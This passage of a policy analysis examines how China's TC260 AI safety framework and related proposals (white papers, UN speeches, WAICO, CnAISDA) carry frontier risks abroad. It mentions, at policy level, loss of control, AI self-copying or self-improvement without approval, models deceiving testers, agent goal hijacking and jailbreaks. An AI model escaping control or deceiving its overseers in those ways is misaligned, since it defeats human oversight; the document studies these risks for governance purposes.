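The article presents weapons and runaway AI as things China worries about, but the examples near its end, under the heading "China solution", are labels on AI-generated content, ways to trace where it came from, and tools for detecting deepfakes in court evidence and government information. The law professor Hong Yanqing told readers that the labeling rules were in line with American and European approaches. It is a little odd to call the rules a Chinese solution when this is his main argument for them, but the similarity may help China promote them, because a government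 can accept labeling without taking sides between China and the West.

In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article from the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Lin (2025) covers frontier risk in only two short phrases, on "potential weaponization" and on "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development". Much of the rest is about balance, consensus and cooperation. Lin also writes that version 1.0 of the framework drew "widespread international attention", but names no country as an example.

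For version 3.0, China Daily published English excerpts from the state television interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng. He discussed agents, open source and supply chains, and said that innovation without safety could become destructive. The excerpts don't mention loss of control, although it is in the title of one of the framework's five principles. Wen also said that major countries should build trust and learn from each other's practices, which is a more modest message than offering them a solution.

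Some of the promotion can look like foreign praise. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era* (2026), which has the words "the world looks to China for solutions" in its subtitle, appeared on the website of AAP, an Australian news agency. The text came through PR Newswire, which distributes press releases for its clients, so the subtitle is a Chinese newspaper's opinion of how the world sees China.

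### White papers

Government white papers carry more authority than newspaper articles, and a foreign ministry would look to them for China's official position. The May 2025 national security white paper covers the supervision system in one sentence. In the English version, China "has established a regulatory and assessment system for AI safety and security". The verb in the Chinese version is *goujian*, which means to build or construct. Chinese verbs have no tense, so a Chinese reader could take the sentence to mean that the work is still going on.

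The Third Plenum had called for a supervision system only ten months earlier. Elsewhere, the same white paper says China is still working on "establishing security oversight mechanisms" for new technologies and speeding up AI legislation. Like Ding's similar claim in Davos, "has established" is fair for public chatbots but could easily lead a foreign government to conclude that China had a finished system ready to copy. The sentence on AI also doesn't say which dangers the system covers, even though the white paper discusses biological and nuclear safety immediately afterwards.

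China's State Council Information Office then published a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, in June 2026. Its passage on AI lists the Global AI Governance Initiative, a UN resolution China promoted, two action plans, a group of friendly countries, a development project, the proposal for WAICO and an initiative on spreading the use of AI. It describes some of these as "Chinese wisdom and solutions". The list omits the framework, which was by then in its second version. The passage mentions human control only for weapon systems.

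The government wrote the white paper to introduce China's proposals and actions in global governance, so the framework's absence from the list suggests that the government did not see it as one of them.

The arms control white paper of November 2025, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English, comes closest to TC260's warning about weapons. Its chapter on chemical weapons points to growing concern about the convergence of AI and dual-use chemicals, and mentions an international workshop on AI and chemical safety that China hosted with the global chemical weapons watchdog. In a later chapter that doesn't mention AI, the government warns that scientific progress has given non-state actors, such as terrorists, more ways to acquire weapons of mass destruction. TC260 had connected these points a year earlier, when it wrote that AI could help non-experts make such weapons.

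The section on AI covers its use by armed forces. The government wants people to control weapon systems and take final responsibility for them. This is also a kind of human control, but it wouldn't stop a civilian company from losing control of a model.

### At the United Nations

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was a good occasion to bring up the framework. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, and TC260 had been writing about all three for two years. A month before the meeting, the UN's scientific panel had warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) from UNRIC, the UN's information center for Western Europe.

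China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke on "Bridging AI Divides", meaning the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), he called for help with capacity building and a "secure, and reliable" future. He also defended "digital sovereignty", the right of countries to choose AI products without having to take sides. The summary mentions the Global AI Governance Initiative but neither the framework nor any frontier risk. The theme partly explains this, since a speech about access to AI would not naturally include a warning about pathogens.

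Two weeks later China submitted a position paper to a UN cybersecurity meeting in New York, where AI risk was more relevant to the topic. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the paper calls for effective responses to AI's cybersecurity risks and for updated international rules. This addresses one frontier risk in general terms. The ministry gives more space to every country's right to choose its own path for developing AI.

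If every country may choose its own path, China can't easily insist that others adopt its safety measures, or object when a country chooses to do without them. This matters little for labels on synthetic videos, but it matters more for frontier risks. A country that lets its companies release models that help with bioweapons also exposes its neighbors to a danger they didn't choose.

On 31 July Ambassador Fu Cong briefed representatives of more than 70 countries and international organizations at UN headquarters. China Daily (2026) reports that he summarized Xi's speech in Shanghai, including the point about keeping AI "secure and under human control". Asked about regulation, he said that too much of it would "stifle innovation", but that giving companies free rein could expose societies to AI's dangers. In the newspaper's account, he did not mention that China had a detailed framework for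 striking this balance, with a third version only weeks away, though the question was an obvious opportunity to do so.

Fu spent more time on WAICO, as Chinese diplomats had the previous autumn. In September 2025, the month TC260 released version 2.0, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a statement about the coming Global Dialogue. The ministry celebrated the first anniversary of the AI capacity-building plan and its benefits for healthcare, farming and disaster warning, then discussed WAICO.

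China gave its clearest warning about AI at the UN before the framework was published. In the 2023 Security Council speech quoted by MIRI, Ambassador Zhang Jun asked countries to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" and to test and evaluate AI throughout its life. China's later warnings there have been less clear, even though the models of 2026 are much more capable than those of 2023. The setting explains some of this, because the Security Council deals with threats to peace, while Jia and Fu were mostly addressing countries that want better access to AI.

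### Through standards bodies

The framework could also spread abroad through international standards. TC260 turns parts of it into Chinese standards, and TC260's parent body, the Standardization Administration of China, represents the country at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). China can propose its standards to ISO, and if enough other national bodies vote for one, companies around the world may follow it.

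Chinese officials want parts of the framework to spread through international standards. In a guide to standards for the AI industry, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the government asks officials to coordinate the "internationalization of standards" with standards research and implementation. But the stated goal is to seize opportunities for China's AI industry. Labeling is the part of the framework most likely to spread this way, because China already has finished standards on it. China's work on a risk-grading standard would matter more for frontier risk, but an international version could well include the grades without the warnings that explain why TC260 wanted them.

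### Who is the framework for?

Sheehan and Singer asked in 2025 whether TC260 writes mainly for foreigners or for Chinese institutions. They explained that if the framework is mainly diplomacy, its warnings about weapons and loss of control may be there to make China look responsible, whereas warnings in a mainly domestic document are more likely to reflect what Chinese experts believe and what regulators will do next.

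The framework's text and its English translation suggest that it is meant partly for a foreign audience. TC260 linked version 1.0 to Xi's initiative and hoped to build consensus among governments. It also pays for an English translation every year, which Chinese companies and officials don't need. Sheehan and Singer found a few calls for international cooperation in version 2.0, such as sharing information on new AI threats.

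The argument that the framework is meant for a domestic audience is based on two facts. Chinese standards followed version 1.0, and TC260 chose to launch version 2.0 at China's Cybersecurity Week instead of at the UN.

Sheehan and Singer found the domestic case for the framework stronger than the international one. They wrote that the framework lets China "lead by example" abroad with a detailed "Chinese approach", but doesn't prepare any specific agreement.

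The launch of version 3.0 mostly supports them. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, and the drafters named in the launch notice are Chinese institutions. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai two months earlier, would have been a far better place to reach foreign governments. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) lists the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand among those who attended. TC260 may have had a practical reason to wait, since it took much of the wording of its principles from the speech Xi gave at WAIC. But it had also launched the first two versions at Cybersecurity Week, so it seems to have chosen the event out of habit.

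Version 3.0 has moved a little the other way. It calls for common norms on catastrophic risks and consensus on loss of control, which an international agreement could cover, and it mentions WAICO, which could host one. The framework still doesn't propose any obligations, and a standards committee can't negotiate a treaty. This is close to the split Geopolitechs had expected, with the CAC working at home and WAICO abroad.

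"Leading by example" may be too generous, because China's ambassadors apparently didn't point to the framework at the UN in July 2026. A diplomat from a small country who attended Fu's briefing would have learned about WAICO but would still have had to find the framework on a Chinese regulator's website.

The evidence that the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience is therefore stronger than when Sheehan and Singer wrote. This is a mildly encouraging sign that Chinese regulators take frontier risk seriously, because a government that included these warnings to impress foreigners would probably have publicized them more widely abroad.

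### Praise, citation and adoption

SESEC, whose specialists explain Chinese standards to Europeans, called version 1.0 of the framework a neutral and adaptable "toolbox" that was "well-suited for international adoption". This is probably the most favorable foreign assessment of the framework. SESEC was judging whether other countries could use it, and didn't report that any had.

Governments have praised China's AI diplomacy more than the framework itself. At Fu's briefing, Pakistan's ambassador said that the results of the Shanghai conference provided "a clear and action-oriented framework" for international progress, but he meant the conference, not TC260's document. Moses Jeres, a diplomat from Zambia, welcomed promises made in Shanghai on computing infrastructure and "AI standards frameworks", but said that the main constraint for most African countries was access to computing power.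 Quoted out of context, either man's remarks could be mistaken for support for the framework.

Researchers often cite the framework. AGORA, an American database of AI laws and policies, lists it as *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, and the database's editors picked it as especially important or interesting. The entry gives a date when the framework was "enacted", which could lead users to mistake voluntary guidance for a law. Analysts at Carnegie, MIRI and elsewhere also study Chinese texts on AI risk closely, but mostly to learn China's views. None of this changes what companies in other countries have to do.

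Adopting the framework would mean putting part of it into a country's own law, standards or official guidance, or signing a joint text that endorsed it. The Chinese white papers' passages on AI, the reports of Jia's and Fu's remarks, and the state-media articles about the framework contain no confirmed case of a foreign government adopting either the framework or the supervision system. Chinese officials would have good reason to publicize such a case, so there probably isn't a prominent one.

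A less prominent case of adoption could exist. A ministry might copy TC260's risk classes into a guideline without giving credit, or a working group at ISO or the UN's telecommunications agency might take up a Chinese draft based on the framework. Ruling this out would require comparing the framework with national AI laws, international standards and China's joint statements with its partners, so the question remains open.

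Even if Malaysia or Brazil introduced rules that closely matched China's, it might have taken them from China, from Europe or from neither. Many governments, including the European Union, grade AI by risk, and Hong stressed how much China's labeling rules have in common with Western ones. Rules that shared TC260's more distinctive features, such as its five risk levels combined with its three grading factors, or its four groups of agent risks, would be better evidence of Chinese influence.

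The easiest parts to adopt would be fairly ordinary. Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for organizations that deploy and run AI applications and for the people who use them, and a section on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. A country without its own AI developers could use all of these. It would have less use for advice on how to train a model safely, and could do little about self-improving AI in another country's laboratory beyond asking that country's government how it was addressing the issue.

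## How much frontier risk is in China's proposals to other governments?

Other governments could learn of China's warnings without reading the framework, because China has also written a series of short proposals for them since October 2023. These proposals have recommended methods of governing AI, such as grading and testing, since before the framework existed, but they rarely specify which dangers the methods are for.

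### The proposals of 2023 to 2025

Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In the Chinese text, China describes AI's risks as hard to foresee and asks countries to make the technology safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. It describes political danger most fully, opposing the use of a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread false information or interfere in another country's internal affairs and social system. The summary in *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), an entry in the American AI policy database AGORA, highlights disinformation and violations of sovereignty. China devotes one clause to terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups, asking countries to work together against their misuse of AI.

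Later in the initiative, China recommends testing AI systems according to their level of risk, managing them by tier and category, and responding quickly to problems. It also asks AI developers to make sure that AI always remains under human control. Developers are a better target for this request than users, to whom TC260 gave the task eleven months later in version 1.0 of the framework.

China presented its next proposal, the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), at WAIC in July 2024. The declaration opens with "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics". China thus used the word "unprecedented" about AI's challenges to foreign guests before Xi used it about AI's risks at the Politburo the following April, which specialists noticed. The declaration also repeats the 2023 advice on testing by risk level and the clause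 on terrorists, and says that governance should rest on human decision-making and supervision.

The AI Capacity-Building Action Plan followed in September 2024, the same month as version 1.0 of the framework. It mainly covers help for developing countries with infrastructure, training and data. On safety, China supports a common way of assessing AI risks under the UN that takes developing countries' interests into account, but the plan does not specify which risks would be assessed.

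The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has a much fuller safety section. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), AI brings "unprecedented opportunities for development" and "unprecedented risks and challenges", almost exactly what Xi had told the Politburo three months earlier. One of the plan's 13 sections is about safety governance. In the translation by Geopolitechs, China asks countries to:

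- assess risks promptly and prepare measures against them
- explore "tiered and categorized management"
- set up systems for testing and evaluating AI risks
- share information on threats and build emergency response mechanisms
- make AI services traceable, to prevent misuse
- invest in research on making AI safer, more transparent and easier to interpret

The last item could matter for loss of control, because a developer who can see how a model reaches its answers is more likely to notice if it is deceiving its testers. But China gives no reason for including it. A ministry could follow the whole section by testing a chatbot for bias and leaks of personal data, without testing whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

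In other sections of the plan, China suggests that countries recognize one another's safety testing platforms, which could spare a small country from building its own. This would work only if the platforms tested for the same things. The plan also supports safety standards for open-source communities and the open flow of "non-sensitive technical resources". "Non-sensitive" implies that some resources should not flow freely, but the plan doesn't identify them. It also calls for a widely accepted safety governance framework, but doesn't mention the similarly named document that China published ten months earlier.

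Two months later, and eight days after version 2.0 of the framework came out, China used a meeting on global development to propose the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, which is about spreading the use of AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) starts by calling AI "inherently empowering" and then discusses its deep integration into the economy and society. TC260 had just given a Chinese audience its most detailed account yet of terrorists learning about weapons from AI models.

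Chinese scholars make a similar division between home and abroad. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, lists version 2.0 of the framework under China's national policies, and the Action Plan, the AI+ initiative and the proposal for WAICO under its international policy. China was not the only country talking more about development. The team thinks that governments generally are putting less emphasis on security in their AI policies, and cites the AI summits in Paris and India, which moved away from safety, and the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes.

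### The texts of July 2026

China released two more proposals at WAIC on 17 July 2026, the day Xi spoke there about loss of control. The cooperation plan from the NDRC, China's planning agency, has eight parts, most of which are about supplying data, computing power, open-source software, applications and training. Its safety paragraph covers cyber threats, misuse and transparency. Xinhua's first English report on the plan translated *anquan* as "security", but its second, *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026), used "AI safety governance". The NDRC published ten case studies with the plan, under the title *AI from China Benefits the World*.

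The other proposal concerns AI agents and came from the CAC, the regulator that guides TC260's work on the framework. The CAC wants agents made by different companies in different countries to be able to identify one another, communicate and work together. *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, points out that the initiative is a non-binding invitation.

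Only one of the document's ten points is about safety. In the Chinese text, the CAC asks for a safety framework covering an AI agent's whole life cycle, attention to agents' deep effects on cybersecurity, and responsible release and use. It also says agents should never cross the "safety bottom line" or the "red line" of human dignity, but it doesn't define either term.

Elsewhere, the CAC urges countries to help groups of agents advance from "controllable interaction" to "autonomous coordination". In context this is a technical goal, and the CAC probably didn't mean that people should give up control. But the phrasing is odd for a regulator, because it makes controllability sound like an early stage that agents should move past.

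The agent risks that TC260 described two months later, such as hijacked goals, are harder to manage when agents from many companies can communicate, because each new connection is another possible source of malicious instructions. The CAC must have known about at least some of these risks in July. Samm Sacks, a China specialist who attended WAIC, reports in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the smaller sessions discussed legal liability for agents, identity numbers for humanoid robots, and technical standards for agents that work across borders.

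The CAC also asks countries to respect different models of governance and avoid "one-way export". It can still offer its own framework as an example, but it would look inconsistent if it pressed other countries to adopt it.

The strongest language on frontier risk that week was in the Chair's Statement of the conference. Such a statement is normally the host's account of a meeting, which the guests don't sign, so it is best read as a Chinese text. Four of the statement's 15 points are about safety and security. According to Jiemian, the chair said that advances in frontier AI pose "potential threats to critical infrastructure" in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The chair also said that leading AI companies should be prudent in their research, give large models "necessary guardrails" and guard against "systemic risks". Agents, the chair added, need clear limits on what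 they may decide and do, and a record of their behavior.

These points are more useful to a foreign regulator than anything in the two proposals, because they identify who should act and name some of the systems in danger. They also address the companies that build the most capable models, whereas most of China's advice is for governments in general. But the chair didn't say what a guardrail should prevent a model from doing. The statement also calls on countries to keep AI under human control, but it doesn't use the phrase "loss of control", which Xi had used on the opening day. It doesn't mention testing models either, though the 2025 Action Plan did.

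Yao Xu, who led the Fudan report, is more impressed. In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, an article for the state news agency, Yao (2026) argues that the points on guardrails, agents and infrastructure show AI governance moving from principles to concrete problems. That is true compared with the 2023 initiative. He also warns against fixed rules for a technology that keeps changing. But a fixed rule against releasing a model that can help build a biological weapon would stay useful longer than most, because the weapon will be just as dangerous in five years.

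A week after WAIC, China hosted an AI forum of APEC, the group of Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States. The forum's statement (APEC, 2026) barely covers frontier risk. The members support "secure" AI, reliable infrastructure and consumer trust, but don't mention human control, weapons or emergency response. They are slightly more cautious about open-source models than China is in its own proposals, and encourage support for those with "strong security assurance through development and deployment". This condition is sensible because developers can't recall open-source models after releasing them.

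### The framework's elements in the proposals

The table compares the framework's nine frontier-risk elements with four of these texts. "Named" means a reader could tell which danger or tool the text means. "General wording" means a broader phrase that points toward it. A phrase like "safety bottom line", which could cover any danger, doesn't count. Quotations from the Action Plan are from the Geopolitechs translation.

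| Element | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | CAC agent initiative, 2026 | Chair's Statement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | General wording: human control | General wording: "safety and controllability" | Absent | General wording: "human control" |
| Recursive self-improvement | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear misuse | General wording: misuse by terrorists | General wording: "misuse and abuse" | Absent | General wording: misuse by "terrorist and extremist forces" |
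| AI-enabled cyberattack | General wording: misuse by criminals | General wording: "threat information sharing" | General wording: agents' effects on cybersecurity | Named: threats to "critical infrastructure" |
| Spread of open-weight models | Absent | General wording: "safety standards for open-source communities" | Absent | General wording: open source "in a responsible manner" |
| Risk grading | Named: tiers and categories | Named: "tiered and categorized management" | Absent | Named: "tiered and category-based management" |
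| Safety assessment | Named: testing by risk level | Named: "risk testing and evaluation systems" | General wording: safety over an agent's whole life | General wording: "technical monitoring" |
| Emergency shut-off | General wording: rapid response | General wording: "emergency response mechanisms" | Absent | General wording: "emergency response systems" |
| Human final decision | General wording: human control | Absent | Absent | General wording: limits on agents' "decision-making authority" |

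The first five rows are hazards and the last four are governance tools. Tools are named in 5 of their 16 cells, and hazards in 1 of their 20. That one is debatable because the chair wrote about threats to infrastructure without using the word "attack". Someone else might mark a few cells differently, but it would take many changes to put hazards ahead.

Including the other proposals wouldn't change the result. The Shanghai Declaration would be rated much like the 2023 initiative, though it mentions human decisions more clearly. The NDRC's plan would be rated "general wording" for cyberattacks and "absent" for weapons. It would also be rated "general wording" for loss of control, because it lists "controllable" among its ethical principles. APEC's statement has little on frontier risk apart from its condition on open-source models.

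The four proposals in the table contain plenty of emergency response measures, but none includes a stop button, which China's UN ambassador and TC260 had both asked for by 2025. Emergency response can mean a phone number, a team of engineers and a plan for telling the public, all of which help after a chatbot leaks medical records. A stop button is useful only if someone expects to have to stop an AI that is still running.

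Recursive self-improvement is the only element missing from all four. It was added to the framework late, so its absence from the 2023 initiative isn't surprising. Its absence in July 2026 is harder to explain by timing, because the scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI had warned about recursive self-improvement at WAIC a year earlier.

### What appeared abroad first

China often proposed tools for managing AI risk abroad before adding them to its domestic framework. It recommended risk levels, testing and tiered management to the world in October 2023, and TC260 put them into version 1.0 of the framework in September 2024. This fits TC260's description of version 1.0 as a way to implement Xi's initiative.

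The phrase about AI "always" remaining under human control took longer to enter the framework's principles. It came from Xi's speech in Shanghai and appeared in version 3.0.

Agents are a less certain case. The CAC and the conference chair both published advice on them in July 2026, two months before TC260's new appendix. But the appendix has nine pages of technical guidance, so TC260 was probably already drafting it in July. The chair's request for limits on what agents may decide and for ways to trace what they did might have come from the same experts.

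Many of the tools started in diplomacy, and TC260 filled in the details at home, so the tools did not move abroad from the framework more readily than the hazards did. The hazards mostly came later, from TC260 and the experts who advise it, and have not passed easily into China's proposals to other governments. Anyone comparing only the 2025 framework with the 2025 Action Plan would see tools in both and could easily misjudge where they came from.

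### Following weapons misuse abroad

China's proposals to other governments give less detail on the misuse of AI for weapons than its domestic framework does. TC260 named nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in version 1.0 of the framework, explained in version 2.0 how terrorists could learn to make them from AI models, and proposed remedies such as filtering the training data.

The closest diplomatic wording is in the Chair's Statement, which says countries should "jointly prevent and fight against the abuse and malicious use of AI technologies" by terrorists, extremists and organized criminals. It also says they should set up crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale".

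The sentence still mentions terrorists, but it omits the weapons, the explanation of how a model could help, and all of TC260's remedies. An official in an interior ministry who read only this sentence would probably think of propaganda, online fraud and perhaps drones, and might arrange for the police to share information with their counterparts abroad. That is worth doing, but it wouldn't lead anyone to ask an AI company whether its latest model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus.

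An official who read version 2.0 would at least know to ask. The next questions would be what data the company filtered out, whether the model can search the internet, and what happens if someone downloads the weights and removes the safeguards. Asking these questions requires little technical knowledge once somebody has explained the problem.

The sentence about terrorists is also older than the framework. The 2023 initiative has nearly the same wording and lists the same three groups. The main addition is the global emergency response, which is a good idea for biological weapons in particular because an outbreak would soon cross borders and one country's emergency plan wouldn't be enough. Otherwise, China's diplomats seem to have kept a stock phrase about terrorism while the country's technical experts learned much more about what terrorists might do with AI.

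Vague wording has some advantages. Governments that disagree about frontier AI can all oppose terrorism, and China could later argue that the wording always included biological weapons. A detailed public account of how models help with weapons could also suggest ways to misuse them, although TC260's framework describes the danger without giving instructions. China could repeat that description in a proposal with little extra risk, because the framework is already online in English.

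### What is in the WAICO agreement?

The proposals have no staff or budget to carry them out. WAICO might have both, so it is the most likely place for China's advice to turn into regular work with other governments. China proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 and was still speeding up preparations in June 2026, according to a government press conference reported by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The signing took place on 16 July 2026.

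The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarizes WAICO's founding agreement. It describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is headquartered in Shanghai. WAICO will promote cooperation and global governance, and ensure the "healthy, orderly development" of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xi used the same formula for AI in China at the Politburo session in April 2025, so this is another case of a domestic instruction becoming an international one, this time in a treaty.

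The ministry's summary doesn't specify which risks "safe" covers, and they could range from runaway AI to a faulty translation app. It includes no duty for members to test models, report accidents or hold back dangerous releases.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet countries, gives the clearest list of what WAICO will do. WAICO's objectives are to expand cooperation, widen access to AI, and promote "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI. Its main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make different systems work together, and support open source.

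Safety is among WAICO's objectives, but none of its functions is dedicated to it. Members could use the work on technical standards to agree on a common test for dangerous abilities, though they could also spend years on data formats. The work on open source could help too, since many members will use Chinese models that their own citizens can download and alter. WAICO could ask developers to publish test results before release, but it could just as easily promote the models and leave the testing to someone else.

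The Chair's Statement describes WAICO's purpose mostly as development. The organization is supposed to "bridge the AI divide" by helping countries of the Global South build their capacity in innovation, application and governance. Its principles include respect for sovereignty and for the diversity of civilizations. The statement mentions no safety institute, scientific panel or testing program within the organization.

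The Slovak institute CEIAS, which studies Asia, published a collection of expert views, *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, in early August 2026. In it, Veronika Blablová of CEIAS wrote that little was known about WAICO's funding, how it would function, or its specific initiatives. She listed what Xi had promised developing countries: AI training and seminars, cooperation centers with other regions, and a weather warning system that uses AI. A good storm warning could save many more lives next year than any text on superintelligence, but members would learn little about frontier risk from these projects unless the training covers it.

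### Who has joined?

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement at the ceremony. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Caixin Global (2026) also names Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia. Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan signed too.

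More countries joined two weeks later. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Dominica signed on 30 July. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania followed on 31 July, bringing the total to at least 37. Brunei and Togo sent ministers to Beijing, while most of the others signed through their embassies.

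Together, WAICO's signatories have a large population and considerable influence at the UN, but China is the only one known to develop models near the frontier. WAICO can't settle rules between the main developers of frontier AI because the United States isn't a member. It could still bind China, which would be significant, and the other members would have good reason to ask for this. They are the likely customers for Chinese models and would suffer if one of those models helped an attacker shut down a port or a power grid.

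WAICO is also outside the UN system, as Caixin Global notes, although China's 2025 Action Plan calls the UN the primary channel for governing AI. The two could complement each other if WAICO trained officials and ran projects while the UN dealt with global rules. They could also compete for the same ministers' time, and a small foreign ministry might be able to send someone to only one.

### What do supporters and critics expect from it?

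WAICO's supporters mostly talk about who gets a say in governing AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table." His support is valuable to China because WAICO could have looked like a rival to the UN. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought WAICO could become a leading institution for the future of AI.

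Yao sees practical value in a permanent organization where governments could discuss AI policy, coordinate their rules and run projects together. This is probably the best argument for WAICO. China's declarations have come out about once a year, each replacing the last. An organization with an office and regular meetings could follow up on them if its members wanted to.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's collection, calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. She says China's earlier attempts to found organizations for governing technology haven't been particularly successful. She thinks this offer is more attractive than most, but she won't be convinced that it is gaining traction until a broader range of countries signs. The eight that signed at the end of July, including Georgia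 and Vietnam, are a start, but none of them is a rich Western democracy.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks critics in Washington can too easily dismiss China's promises because Washington isn't the audience. Most countries have no frontier laboratory and fear missing out on AI. She also doubts that China would put diversity and equality ahead of its own political preferences. Taiwan, for example, is building its own language model to reduce its dependence on Chinese models and data, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

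Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, makes the most serious criticism in the CEIAS collection. He argues that WAICO can matter without replacing existing institutions, by training officials, bringing governments together and helping set standards until China's approach looks normal. Its members can then promote that approach elsewhere. He expects the approach to give states control over information with little regard for human rights. He is especially worried about Serbia, a European country that gave WAICO early legitimacy. Even so, he calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

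The same process could spread good safety practices. If officials from 37 countries learned in Shanghai how to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, some of them would go home and ask for the results of such tests. But China would have to include this in the course, which WAICO's published aims don't require. Much of the content of China's existing tests concerns political speech, which is another reason for caution. The same training could both confirm Caster's worry and make AI safer.

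Blablová doubts that norms will spread mainly through documents, and thinks they may spread with Chinese infrastructure and models instead. On present evidence, she sees WAICO mainly as a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries. She notes that some leading Chinese models have proved easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. A country that adopts such a model also adopts its weaknesses, and documents about human control don't remove them. But she thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged stricter testing of Chinese and other models.

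Thin profit margins could tempt AI companies to test their models less carefully. Alicia García Herrero, chief economist for Asia Pacific at the bank Natixis, points out in the same collection that companies struggle to charge much for models that anyone can download, and that fierce competition reduces their profits further. She is writing about commercial strength, but careful testing also costs money and delays releases. WAICO's members could help by agreeing on one set of tests, so that developers wouldn't have to repeat them for every country, and by refusing to use models in hospitals and power grids without the results.

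## Do expert channels and talks with the United States carry more?

China addresses its proposals to all governments, but Chinese scientists and officials also discuss AI risk with smaller groups of foreigners, sometimes much more specifically. How much we can learn about Chinese policy from these talks depends on who is speaking. Diplomats call talks between officials "Track 1" and talks between private experts "Track 2", but two of the main channels fall between the two.

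| Channel | Who takes part for China | How official is it? |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists and former officials | Private (Track 2) |
| CnAISDA | Universities, laboratories and research institutes | In between. Its leaders say the government supports it |
| World Internet Conference report | Experts from universities, companies and state bodies | In between. Advice from an organization close to the CAC |
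| China-US AI dialogue | Officials, with Xi at summits | Official (Track 1) |

### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. In Shanghai in July 2025, shortly before WAIC, participants including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao signed a statement warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. The signatories wanted developers to show that a model is safe before deploying it, and governments to agree on red lines that no AI system may cross and that outsiders can verify.

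At an earlier meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists gave examples of red lines, saying that an AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks. Six months later TC260 listed most of these dangers in version 1.0 of its framework, but it left out self-improvement until 2025. The scientists' statements do not bind any government, but Yao is also prominent in CnAISDA, which has closer ties to the state.

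### Who does CnAISDA speak for?

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to study the origins of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The network launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, a fitting place because the network's main job was to represent China abroad.

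CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. The Chinese name also says "research network" instead of "Association". "Network" is the better description, since the members kept their own identities and jobs. They include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and CCID, a research center under the industry ministry. CnAISDA uses an address and phone number at Tsinghua.

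Unlike the others, CCID had played little part in international AI policy, and much of its work supports industry, including the Chinese semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative help or represent the development side among the many safety specialists.

CnAISDA's leaders say the government supports them. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. CnAISDA's best-known figures besides Yao are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. People with these careers can carry messages between foreign experts and Chinese officials, but a foreign government can't treat what they say as a Chinese commitment.

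The British and American institutes test models themselves, while CnAISDA did not appear to have been set up to do so. Some of its members run tests, for example of whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear. A foreign institute that wants to compare results would therefore have to deal with those members.

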